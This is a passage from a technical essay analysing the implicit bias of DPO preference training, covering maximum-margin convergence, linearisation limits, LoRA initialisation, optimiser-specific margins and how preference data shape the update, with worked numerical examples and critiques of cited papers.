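So the update is a weighted sum of the pair features, where each pair's weight is the gradient factor it has accumulated. In the linearised model, this is exact from the start of training.

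The last step is to let $T$ go to infinity and apply the theorem. Lemma 1 of Sasaki and Sato's paper states that the direction of the update converges to the maximum-margin direction,

$$\frac{\Delta\theta(T)}{\|\Delta\theta(T)\|} \to u^* = \arg\max_{\|u\|\le 1}\ \min_i\ \langle u, \Phi_i\rangle,$$

and that $u^*$ is a positively weighted sum of the features of the support pairs alone.

The other pairs' share of the update goes to zero because their accumulated weights stay bounded while the update keeps growing. The margin of a support pair grows like $\log t$, so its gradient factor shrinks like $1/t$, and the integral of that factor diverges. If another pair's margin grows twice as fast, its factor shrinks like $1/t^2$, which has a finite integral.

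In this model $\beta$ has no effect on the limit, because it multiplies every pair feature by the same number, but it changes how quickly training approaches that limit.

### An example with ten pairs

Suppose a model with two weights is trained on ten preference pairs. Nine pairs have the feature vector (4, 0) and one has (0, 1). The nine could be copies of one comparison, or they could come from different prompts but show the same easily learned preference, such as a preference for longer responses.

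At the start, every pair has a gradient factor of 0.5, so the first step points along the sum of the features, (36, 1), which is almost entirely the common lesson. In the limit, the update points along the maximum-margin direction, (1, 4), because the shortest update that gives every pair a margin of at least 1 is (0.25, 1). This direction does not depend on the number of copies.

Gradient flow on the summed loss has a simple solution here because the two weights do not interact. If $m$ is the margin of each of the nine common pairs and $b$ is the margin of the rare one, then

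$$m + e^m = 1 + 144\,t, \qquad b + e^b = 1 + t.$$

The update is $(m/4,\ b)$. In the table below, the ratio is the update's first coordinate divided by its second, and the last column compares the smallest margin per unit length with the best possible value.

| Time | Margin of common pairs | Margin of rare pair | Ratio | Average loss | Share of maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0.69 | 3% |
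| 1 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0.056 | 35% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.011 | 79% |
| 100 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.0011 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 0.43 | 0.0001 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 0.34 | 0.0000001 | 98% |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

Both margins grow like $\log t$, but the common pairs keep a lead of about $\log 144 \approx 5$. The direction turns slowly because this lead shrinks only relative to the growing margins. For large $t$ the ratio is about $0.25 + 1.24/\log t$, so halving its distance from 0.25 means squaring the training time. The ratio would not fall to 0.26 until $t \approx 10^{54}$.

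Suppose we add an eleventh pair with the feature (4, 4). The update (0.25, 1) gives it a margin of 5, which is above 1, so it is not a support pair and the limit stays the same. The ten original pairs each have a margin of exactly 1 under that update, so they are all support pairs. Reaching the maximum-margin direction therefore does not guarantee that only a few pairs matter.

Copying examples has no effect on the limiting direction for separable data in general. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, studied linear classifiers with a weight on each example's loss, which is equivalent to including the example several times. They proved that the weights don't change the limiting direction, but their bound on the distance from that direction is smaller when the weights resemble those in the maximum-margin solution. Matching those weights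 in the ten-pair example would give the rare pair 94% of the total weight instead of the 10% it gets from its frequency. The result again requires a loss with an exponential tail. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that the limit does depend on the weights for losses with polynomial tails.

Frequency can still dominate training over the number of steps people run. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image classifier on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits from each other by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. When the rare digits had more weight in the loss, the network had made balanced progress on common and rare digits by step 70. They explain the order of learning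 with a simplified squared-loss model, in which the ordinary and weighted losses lead to the same solution and only the timing differs.

### How long is long enough?

Soudry and colleagues show that the loss generally falls like $1/t$, while the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction falls only like $1/\log t$. They also construct a dataset on which the direction converges no faster than this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent account of the theory, describes late training as "increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction".

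An ordinary DPO run makes one to three passes over its data. Time in the table's gradient flow corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The theorem limits the step size to 1/18 in the ten-pair example, so time 1,000 takes at least 18,000 steps and time 1,000,000 at least 18 million. Each of these steps is a full pass over the ten pairs. Real runs take many steps per pass because they use small batches, but 170,000 comparisons in batches of 64 make only about 2,700 steps per pass, and going from one pass to three adds only 1.1 to $\log t$.

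The loss is a better indicator of how far a run has progressed. At time 1 the average loss in the example is 0.056, the model ranks all ten pairs correctly, and many people would stop training. But the update is still 56 degrees from the maximum-margin direction, compared with 74 degrees at the first step. The argument about the worst-fitted pairs barely applies while the margins are moderate. A pair with a margin of 0.5 has a gradient factor of 0.38, compared with 0.12 for a pair with a margin of 2, so the harder pair has only about three times the weight.

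*Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data* (2022) shows that for moderate training times one can bound the error using the large margin that most of the data allow, instead of the small margin that rare, difficult examples impose. The maximum-margin behaviour appears only later in training.

The slow convergence matters less if the margin is more important than the exact direction. By time 1,000 the smallest margin per unit of length is already 95% of the maximum, although the ratio of the coordinates is still 0.43 instead of 0.25. Gradient descent favours the harder pairs from early on. At time 1 the rare pair accounts for 59% of the accumulated weight, despite being one pair in ten. A concentration of accumulated weight on a few pairs, which Sasaki and Sato measure as a sign of the support set, can therefore appear while the update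 is still far from its limiting direction.

Larger steps would speed up convergence. For the exponential loss, Soudry and colleagues cite a method that increases the step size as the gradient shrinks, and its error falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{t}$ instead of $1/\log t$. Language-model training, however, normally reduces the step size towards the end.

If the maximum-margin direction ranks even one held-out pair wrongly, that pair's margin keeps getting more negative as the update grows, and the average held-out loss rises like $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues observed this pattern in an image classifier, whose validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 between epochs 400 and 4,000 while its validation error fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. A rising held-out loss in a long DPO run therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become worse at ranking responses.

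### Does the linear approximation last?

The linear approximation is most reliable near the starting weights, but the theorem requires the size of the update to grow without bound. As training continues, the linearised model gets closer to its maximum-margin direction, while there is less reason to think that the real network still behaves like the linearised model.

According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the approximation has been proved to hold throughout training for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and use a squared loss, while the support for pretrained language models is empirical. The squared loss is important to the proof because it has a finite target, as in IPO, which training can reach without the weights moving far, whereas the logistic loss has no finite target.

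Penalising distance from the starting weights can keep the approximation accurate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the difference between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation when a regulariser keeps the two close. However, a penalty of fixed strength gives the loss a finite minimum, which generally does not lie in the maximum-margin direction. In the ten-pair example, adding $0.005\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ to the summed loss stops training at a ratio of 0.56. The minimum turns towards (1, 4) only as the penalty shrinks to zero, which also makes the update arbitrarily long again.

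Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linearisation is not guaranteed to hold throughout the training of a large model. In any network, the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ still gives more influence to pairs that the model has not yet fitted. But without the linearisation, the pair features change during training, so the update is no longer a weighted sum of fixed vectors and the theorem no longer determines where training ends up.

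### Contradictory labels

Separability is the least troublesome premise. If a model has more weights than pairs and the pair features are linearly independent, some weight update gives every pair a margin of 1, whatever the labels. This fails, for example, when the same comparison appears with both labels, because its two feature vectors are exact opposites.

*Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (2018) extends the analysis to data that are not fully separable, and Xu and colleagues add example weights. They divide the data into a separable part and an inseparable part. The model's weights converge to a finite point in the directions used by the inseparable part. In the remaining directions they grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of a maximum-margin solution for the separable part.

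For example, suppose the model from before has a third weight, and the data include another comparison that labellers judged four times, three times one way and once the other. Its feature is (0, 0, 1) for the majority label and (0, 0, −1) for the minority label. The third weight converges to the log-odds of the vote, $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, so here the number of copies does have a permanent effect. The first two weights behave exactly as in the table. Because they grow without bound, the third weight contributes nothing to the direction of the update in the limit. At time 1 it contributes a good deal, since the first two weights are only 1.2 and 0.4.

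### Starting away from the reference

Lemma 1 also covers runs that do not start at the reference model, where each pair has an initial margin $b_i = m_i(\theta_0)$. It defines the limiting direction as the unit vector $u$ that maximises the smallest value of $\langle u, \Phi_i\rangle + b_i$. This cannot be right in general, because the influence of the fixed offset $b_i$ on the direction should vanish as the margins grow to infinity.

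The ten-pair example shows that the lemma's formula can give the wrong direction. If the rare pair has an offset of 1.6 and the others have zero, the formula gives (3, 4). But late in training the loss on the rare pair is about $e^{-b-1.6}$, or $0.2\,e^{-b}$, which is the same as including a fifth of a copy of the pair. Changing the number of copies does not affect the limit, so gradient flow still converges to the direction (1, 4).

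*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021), which looks for ways to help rare classes, proves a closely related result for linear classifiers. Adding a constant to each class's scores inside the logistic loss leaves the limiting direction unchanged, but multiplying the scores by a constant for each class changes it. The DPO equivalent of such a multiplier would be a separate $\beta$ for each pair. Doubling $\beta$ for the rare pair alone would change its feature to (0, 2) and the limit to (1, 2).

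Another argument shows why offsets drop out. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) treats additive constants as a shift in the starting point, and Soudry and colleagues' theorem holds for every starting point. The same reasoning applies to DPO whenever some weight change produces the required offsets. Such a change always exists if the pair features are linearly independent.

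The error does not affect standard DPO, where training starts at the reference and all the offsets are zero, as Sasaki and Sato assume in their later results. It would matter for a run that continues from an intermediate checkpoint while keeping the old reference, and for losses with a built-in margin, such as the variant in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), which adds a term computed from the reference model and fixed during training. In both cases the linearised model converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the pair features alone, though the offsets can affect where a short run stops.

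A more serious problem is that the theorem is about plain gradient descent, whereas language models are often trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The experiments of Soudry and colleagues suggest that momentum and random batches do not change the limiting direction, but Adam did not converge to that direction in their test.

### Networks that are not linear

A different line of theory avoids the linear approximation. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A network with $L$ layers has this property if it has no bias terms and uses the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Scaling up the weights also scales up the margins, so Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by $\|\theta\|^L$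 to get a normalised margin.

Their main result concerns training after the loss has become low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. For the exponential loss $\mathcal{L}$, summed over examples, it is

$$\tilde\gamma = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L})}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

The numerator is close to the smallest margin because the worst-fitted example dominates the sum, and the approximation becomes more accurate as the weights grow. Lyu and Li also prove that any direction to which the weights converge satisfies the KKT conditions for maximising the normalised margin. These conditions guarantee the largest margin in a linear model but not in a deep network, where gradient descent can converge to a direction with a smaller margin.

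A corollary for smooth networks is easier to compare with DPO. In it, the limiting direction is a maximum-margin direction for a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at that direction. Sasaki and Sato instead use the gradients at the start of training. If the gradients change during training, the two sets of features can give different maximum-margin directions.

These results show that the tendency towards large margins does not depend on a linear approximation. However, they are hard to apply to DPO because they describe the direction of all the weights, whereas the claims about DPO concern the update. A fine-tuned model starts from large pretrained weights, and their contribution to the overall direction would become negligible only after an update far larger than any useful run could make.

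Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are also not homogeneous in general. Many have bias terms, a case that Lyu and Li leave open, and their normalisation layers cancel changes in the scale of earlier weights. The DPO margin may not be homogeneous even if the network is. For two one-token responses, the margin depends on the difference between two of the network's outputs, which could be homogeneous. For longer responses, it also includes the terms that make the probabilities at each position sum to one. These terms no longer cancel once the two texts differ, and they do not scale as a power of the weights.

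Convergence is also slow here. Lyu and Li trained a small image classifier for 10,000 epochs with a fixed step size, and its normalised margin was still rising at the end. The margin rose much faster when they increased the step size as the loss fell, but by then the training loss was below $10^{-800}$.

### A large margin is not a small set of weights

If a DPO run did reach the maximum-margin direction, its update would be a weighted sum of the support pairs' features. When most entries of those features are non-zero, a single support pair is enough to change most of the model's weights. Sasaki and Sato's bound on the number of support pairs therefore limits the number of weights that change only if their separate sparsity assumption also holds.

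The maximum-margin theorem does not imply low rank either. For one pair, the gradient with respect to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token position at which the matrix acts. A prompt of 100 tokens with two responses of 200 tokens each has 500 positions, so the gradient can have rank up to 500. Nine such support pairs could give a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix a full-rank update. The singular values might still be very uneven, but nothing in the theorem implies this.

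This happens because gradient descent maximises the margin for a given Euclidean length, and many small changes add little to that length. Other measures of length favour other kinds of simplicity. Soudry and colleagues point out that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, converges with small enough steps to the maximum margin for a given sum of absolute values. For the earlier pair with margin $2a + b$, that solution changes only the first weight. They also cite a result for models that represent a matrix as a product of two others. Under additional assumptions, gradient descent on the two factors maximises the margin for a given nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values, which does favour low rank. With the same data and loss, a different optimiser or a different way of writing the weights changes which solution counts as the shortest.

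## How the starting point and the optimiser affect the solution

The best-known theory of low-rank bias assumes that the weights start close to zero. Full DPO training starts from large pretrained weights, while LoRA normally starts with one factor at zero and the other at an ordinary size.

### Matrix factorisation from a small start

The classic test problem is matrix completion, which means recovering a matrix from some of its entries. Many matrices usually fit the known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, trained a factor $U$ by gradient descent and used the product $UU^\top$ as the recovered matrix. Even when $U$ was large enough to allow any rank, training tended to find products with a small nuclear norm. They conjectured that the solution is exactly the one with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and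 the starting weights approach zero. At ordinary values, both the step size and the starting weights affected the result.

A growth equation explains where the bias comes from. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied products of $N$ matrices, $W = W_N \cdots W_1$, and showed that under gradient flow each singular value $\sigma_r$ of the product follows

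$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = -N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(W),\, u_r v_r^\top \big\rangle.$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and $u_r$ and $v_r$ are the output and input directions for $\sigma_r$. The negated inner product is the rate at which the loss would fall as $\sigma_r$ increased. Without factorisation ($N=1$), the speed at which $\sigma_r$ changes depends only on this rate. With two factors the speed is also proportional to $\sigma_r$, and with three it is also proportional to $\sigma_r^{4/3}$.

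The extra term comes from the chain rule. If a number $\sigma$ is the product of $a$ and $b$, the gradient for each contains the other as a factor, so $\sigma$ hardly changes when both are small.

Suppose one direction has twice the pull of another and both start at 0.001. With two factors, growth is exponential, so when the stronger direction has grown a thousandfold to 1, the weaker one has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, to about 0.03. Ordinary training would have left them at about 1 and 0.5. If both start at 0.5 instead, the stronger one rises by 0.5 to reach 1 while the weaker one rises by 0.21, so the ratio of the increases is only 2.4. The equation holds for both large and small starts if the factors are initially balanced, meaning that $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$, but it produces a strong bias towards low rank only when the start is small.

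*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes the process as incremental rank learning and notes that, under certain technical conditions, it can be used to prove that training minimises the rank exactly. In experiments on 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, Arora and colleagues found that all factorisations recovered the matrix when given enough entries. With fewer entries, training reached a solution with a lower effective rank but a larger nuclear norm than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The effect was stronger with three factors than with two, and a smaller initialisation strengthened it for two.

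### A counterexample to explanations by norm

These experiments cast doubt on the conjecture, and a two-by-two example shows that no norm can explain every case. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, considered the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where training fits the three known entries and is free to choose $w$. At $w=0$ both singular values are 1, the nuclear norm is as small as possible, and the effective rank is 2. At $w=10$ the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, and the effective rank is 1.06. A low norm therefore requires a small $w$, and a low effective rank requires a large one.

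The sign of the product matrix's determinant at the start of training affects the solution, because it never changes under gradient flow with balanced factors. If the determinant starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries always exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries. As training pushes the off-diagonal entries towards 1 and the known diagonal entry towards 0, the unknown diagonal entry $w$ has to grow without limit. Every norm goes to infinity, while the effective rank falls towards 1. For common random starts, the determinant is positive with probability 0.5, however small the weights are. If the known diagonal entry is slightly different from zero, the guaranteed growth is finite, but the norm can still end up far above the minimum.

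The counterexample uses a squared loss with a finite target, as IPO does. With DPO's logistic loss on separable data, every norm of the update goes to infinity anyway, so the relevant result is the one on nuclear-norm margins that Soudry and colleagues cite for factorised models with an exponential loss. Unlike the squared-loss conjecture, this result holds for starting weights of any size and needs only mild conditions on the step size, though it assumes that the directions of the updates and gradients converge. A norm-based explanation may therefore work for DPO's loss where it fails for IPO's.

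### Deep linear classifiers

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no non-linear operations between them. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that when such a network has a single output and the data are separable, each weight matrix grows without bound and, once normalised, approaches a rank-one matrix. Each layer's output direction also aligns with the next layer's input direction. With the logistic loss and an extra condition on the support vectors, the product of the layers converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, as a single layer does.

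The proof uses the fact that gradient flow keeps $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_k W_k^\top$ constant. The last layer is a single row, so it has rank one, and each earlier layer must match the one after it up to a constant difference. The part of any layer outside its largest singular direction therefore has squared size at most $D$, a constant that depends only on the starting weights. If $D$ is 1 and a layer's squared size grows to 100, at most 1% of it lies outside that direction.

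For a pretrained network, $D$ can be very large, and the weights would have to grow many times over before the bound implied that they were close to rank one. The theorem also concerns the full weights, not the update. Its argument starts from a last layer that is a single row, and therefore rank one, but a language model's last layer has a row for every token. In a preliminary experiment, Ji and Telgarsky found a form of the alignment in a non-linear image classifier, but that network was also trained from scratch.

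### Starting from pretrained weights

Initial weights far from zero can put training in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little relative to their size that the model stays close to its linear approximation. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes this risk and stresses that small initial weights are particularly important for the bias towards low rank. The better the linear approximation describes a DPO run, the stronger the case for the maximum-margin explanation and the weaker the case for low rank through factorisation.

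Pretrained weights could still make the update uneven. In the two-factor growth equation, a direction with a singular value of 10 moves a hundred times as fast as one at 0.1 under the same pull. The update might therefore concentrate in directions that were already strong before DPO began. Attention layers do contain pairs of matrices with no non-linear step between them, but the equation holds only for purely linear networks, so this is a hypothesis about transformers.

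One experiment bears on whether DPO is lazy. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with ordinary DPO and with a version that replaces the network's output with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. Each method learned one update for helpfulness and another for verbosity, using separate sets of 6,000 pairs. Erdogan then added the two updates to the starting weights in various proportions. When he multiplied the verbosity update by up to 5, some ordinary DPO models lost much of their helpfulness, while the models from linearised training changed smoothly.

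The difference suggests that ordinary DPO did not stay in the lazy regime, where the two methods should have found nearly the same updates. This evidence is limited because the reward comparison used only 100 prompts. The checkpoints also came from a search over learning rates, so the updates may have differed in length as well as direction. Measuring the angle between the ordinary and linearised updates would be a more direct test.

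### LoRA's unequal start

LoRA looks closer to matrix factorisation because its update is a product $BA$ that starts at zero. But in the standard set-up only $B$ starts at zero, and $A$ has random entries. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the full matrix, the gradients for the factors are $GA^\top$ for $B$ and $B^\top G$ for $A$. At the start $A$ therefore has no gradient, and one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the full matrix by

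$$-\eta\, G A^\top A.$$

This is the ordinary step restricted to the few random input directions that $A$ contains.

The case where $A$ and $B$ are single numbers shows what happens next. Let $a$ start at $\alpha$ and $b$ at zero, and let $w=ba$ be the update. Gradient flow keeps $a^2-b^2$ equal to $\alpha^2$, and with a pull $p$ the update grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = p\,\sqrt{\alpha^4 + 4w^2}.$$

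While $w$ is much smaller than $\alpha^2/2$, the speed is close to $p\alpha^2$ and doesn't depend on $w$, as in ordinary training. Once $w$ is much larger, the speed is close to $2pw$, which is the growth equation for two factors. The table compares two separate directions, one with twice the pull of the other, when the stronger reaches 0.1.

| Starting size of $A$ ($\alpha$) | Stronger direction | Weaker direction | Ratio |
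|---|---|---|---|
| No factorisation | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0016 | 63 |

A short LoRA run with an $A$ of ordinary size is therefore likely to behave much like linear training on $B$, with little preference for low rank beyond the rank cap. If $A$ has 4,096 columns and its entries have a standard deviation of 1/64, each row has a length of about 1, and a singular value of the update would have to approach 0.5 before the bias became noticeable. In real matrices the directions also interact, and the table does not include this effect.

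In a very long run on separable data, the logistic loss makes $w$ large compared with any $\alpha$, which is why the nuclear-norm result for exponential losses doesn't depend on the starting point. With IPO's finite target, $w$ may stop growing before then, and the size of $A$ then has a lasting effect on the solution.

Ji and Telgarsky's conditions allow one factor to start at zero, as in LoRA, but require a linear network with a single output. So the theory of factorised training that applies most directly to LoRA covers linear models and predates DPO. A simple experiment would be to train on the same preference pairs with the initial $A$ scaled down by different factors and compare the effective ranks of the updates at equal training loss.

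### A different margin for each optimiser

One argument covers several optimisers, each of which always takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same size, measured in a chosen norm. In the linearised model, let $\gamma$ be the largest value that the smallest pair margin can have for an update of size 1. The logistic loss is close to exponential late in training, so we take the loss to be $L = \sum_i e^{-m_i}$, which equals the number of pairs $n$ at the start.

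A tiny step of size $ds$ along the best direction raises every margin by at least $\gamma\,ds$, so it lowers $L$ by at least $\gamma L\,ds$. The optimiser's own step does at least as well. After a total distance $s$ the loss is therefore at most $n e^{-\gamma s}$. The worst-fitted pair alone contributes $e^{-m_{\min}}$ to it, which gives

$$m_{\min} \ge \gamma s - \log n.$$

The size of the update is at most $s$, so its smallest margin per unit of size is at least $\gamma - (\log n)/s$. This lower bound approaches the maximum, $\gamma$, as $s$ grows. With $n = 170{,}000$ pairs, $\log n$ is about 12, so the bound is positive only when $\gamma s$ exceeds about 12.

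| Optimiser | Measure of size | Step for a gradient $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | proportional to $-G$ |
| Sign descent, similar to Adam | largest change in any weight | $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G)$ |
| Spectral descent, similar to Muon | largest singular value | $-\eta\,UV^\top$, where $G=USV^\top$ |

For the earlier pair with margin $2a+b$ and a target of 1, gradient descent finds (0.4, 0.2) and sign descent finds (1/3, 1/3). In the ten-pair example, gradient descent starts along (36, 1) and turns slowly towards (1, 4). Sign descent moves along (1, 1) at every step, because the gradients for the two weights always have the same sign. This direction reaches 73% of the maximum Euclidean margin, compared with 3% for the first step of gradient descent. Both (1, 1) and (1, 4) have the largest possible margin under the maximum norm, which is the norm associated with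 sign descent, so here the choice of optimiser determines the margin but not a unique direction.

The rare pair benefits so much only because it has its own weight. If the common pairs also depended strongly on that weight, their gradients could determine its sign.

**Adam.** Adam keeps running averages $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and $\hat v$ of its square, and changes the weight by $-\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$. At the first step, after a standard correction, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so the change is

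$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Adam's first step moves every weight whose gradient is well above $\epsilon$ in magnitude by about the learning rate $\eta$. With the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, a weight with a gradient of $10^{-3}$ and one with a gradient of $10^{-6}$ move about equally far, whereas gradient descent would move the first a thousand times as far as the second. This works against a sparse update, which requires most weights to stay unchanged. If a run with Adam does leave most weights unchanged, there must be another cause, such as gradients that are exactly zero or numerical rounding.

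In later steps, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign continues to move by about $\eta$ per step, but one whose gradient alternates in sign moves less because its average gradient is near zero. Adam also stops resembling sign descent when the gradients fall far below $\epsilon$. The denominators are then nearly equal, so Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum, which favours the Euclidean margin again. A normal run is probably far from that stage. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 8 billion weights has entries of about $10^{-5}$, a thousand times $\epsilon$.

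Taking the sign of each entry can also raise a matrix's rank. For example, the square matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $i-j+\tfrac12$ has rank two whatever its size, but the matrix of its signs, which has +1 on and below the diagonal and −1 above, has full rank. A full-rank update after training with Adam therefore doesn't imply that the gradients had high rank.

**Muon** is a newer optimiser that averages the gradient of each weight matrix over recent steps and then makes the singular values of that average approximately equal. For the earlier matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1, this raises the effective rank from about 1.9 to 3. Muon approximates spectral descent, which equalises singular values much as sign descent equalises the sizes of individual weight updates, so it works against a low-rank update. Training can still end with a low-rank update if successive steps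 reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others.

This theory applies to linear models. It gives no reason to expect sparse or low-rank updates from Adam or Muon, but the size of the effect in DPO has to be measured. Erdogan used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, for every method. It would be useful to train on the same pairs with several optimisers and compare the updates at equal loss, since different optimisers can change the weights by very different amounts in the same number of steps.

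### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly less than one at every step. It works much like a penalty in the loss, so it is closer to explicit than implicit regularisation. In full fine-tuning, it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the reference model. This adds a small negative multiple of the pretrained weights to the update, which is neither sparse nor low-rank.

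Weight decay can have a very small effect, as in Erdogan's settings. One pass over 6,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes 188 steps. At the highest learning rate in the search, $5\times10^{-5}$, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights by less than 0.1% in total. A weight of 0.02 loses about $2\times10^{-5}$, while Adam's steps could move it by up to about 0.009 if its gradient kept the same sign.

In LoRA, weight decay acts on the factors $A$ and $B$, which pulls the update $BA$ towards zero and the model back towards its starting point. It also favours low rank, because half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of $A$ and $B$ is never less than the nuclear norm of $BA$, and equals it when the factors are balanced. For single numbers, this is the inequality $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2) \ge |ab|$. With an ordinary squared penalty, the smallest penalty for a given update is therefore its nuclear norm.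 This correspondence is only approximate for AdamW, which scales the gradient but not the decay.

Early stopping more directly affects which pairs matter. As in the ten-pair example, a very short run of gradient descent moves the weights along the average pair feature. Adam moves them roughly along the signs of that average, and Muon moves them along the average with its singular values equalised. None of these directions depends on which pairs would eventually become support pairs. The stopping point also depends on the learning rate. The rates in Erdogan's search differed by a factor of ten, so under Adam the weights could travel about ten times as far in the same number of steps. Erdogan selected checkpoints by their performance on held-out data, so those data also helped determine the final update.

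### How much does the SFT model matter?

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, argue that DPO is highly sensitive to the model it starts from. For one gradient step on one pair, they derive the change in the probability of the preferred response:

$$\Delta\pi(y^+) \approx \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\pi(y^+)\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big).$$

The last bracket is the gradient-entanglement condition given earlier. The starting model affects the result through this bracket, which determines whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls, and through $\pi(y^+)$, which scales the change. The paper also argues that when the preferred response loses probability, most of it goes to the response that was already most likely. This conclusion assumes that all responses other than that one and the labelled pair have negligible probability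 and gradients that overlap little with those of the pair, which excludes most of the other responses that could gain probability.

One of their corollaries states that a DPO step never reduces the difference $\pi(y^+) - \pi(y^-)$. This is too strong, and the proof relies on an inequality that reverses when the two gradients have a positive inner product. In the earlier example, the squared gradient lengths are 1 and 4 and the inner product is 1.5. If the preferred and dispreferred responses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, these change in proportion to $0.9\times(-0.5) = -0.45$ and $0.01\times(-2.5) = -0.025$, so the difference shrinks. A small step always widens the gap in log-probability for the pair it trains on, but not necessarily the gap in probability.

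In a test with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the preferred response first gained probability and then lost it, and the bracket changed from positive to negative at the same time. This supports the formula, but it also means the bracket's initial value did not determine the outcome of the run. In another test, 500 answers to "11 × 12" were sampled, and the model was trained on five correct and five incorrect ones. The model's most likely answer became more likely, although it was in neither group.

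The main experiments compare complete training methods. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 44.3% after SFT to 35.4%, slightly below the original model's 36.3%. The accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-1B fell only from 50.5% to 49.6%. By contrast, on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, DPO raised the win rate of a 3-billion-weight model from 44.5% to 50.5% according to one automatic judge and from 43.4% to 48.1% according to another.

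Jian and colleagues propose a bilevel method, in which the outer problem minimises the DPO loss plus a penalty on gradient lengths, while the inner problem keeps the SFT loss close to its minimum. In practice, they train the main weights on the SFT objective and a LoRA adapter on the preferences. The method reached 49.3% and 54.4% on GSM8K. However, it continued SFT during preference training and used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, compared with $3\times10^{-6}$ for plain DPO, so the gain cannot be attributed to a better starting point alone.

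None of these experiments varies the SFT checkpoint while keeping the rest of training fixed, so they show that DPO can do harm from a particular checkpoint but not how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only a single step and that their models are small. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

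The SFT model normally serves as both the starting point and the reference, so changing it changes the loss as well as the start. To separate the two effects, one could compute the reference probabilities from one fixed model and begin DPO from several SFT checkpoints. In the linearised model, the resulting margin offsets would normally not affect the limiting direction, but the direction would still differ between checkpoints because each has its own pair features. Under Ren and Sutherland's squeezing account, DPO from checkpoints with longer SFT should move more probability to responses that were already likely, if those checkpoints have more peaked distributions.

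## How the preference data affect the solution

When the preference pairs have a trait in common, plain gradient descent produces an update that lies mostly along one direction. Such an update is therefore not enough to show that the optimiser is biased towards simple solutions.

### A trait that many pairs share

Suppose that 1,000 pairs in the linearised model have the features

$$\Phi_i = c + 3e_i,$$

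where $c$ is a unit vector common to all pairs, and the $e_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to $c$ and to each other. The common vector could represent politeness, for example, and $e_i$ whatever is peculiar to pair $i$. Each feature has a squared length of 10, and only 10% of it lies along $c$. The average feature is $c + \frac{3}{1000}\sum_i e_i$, which has a squared length of $1 + 9/1000 = 1.009$. More than 99% of that lies along $c$, because averaging preserves what the pairs share and shrinks everything else.

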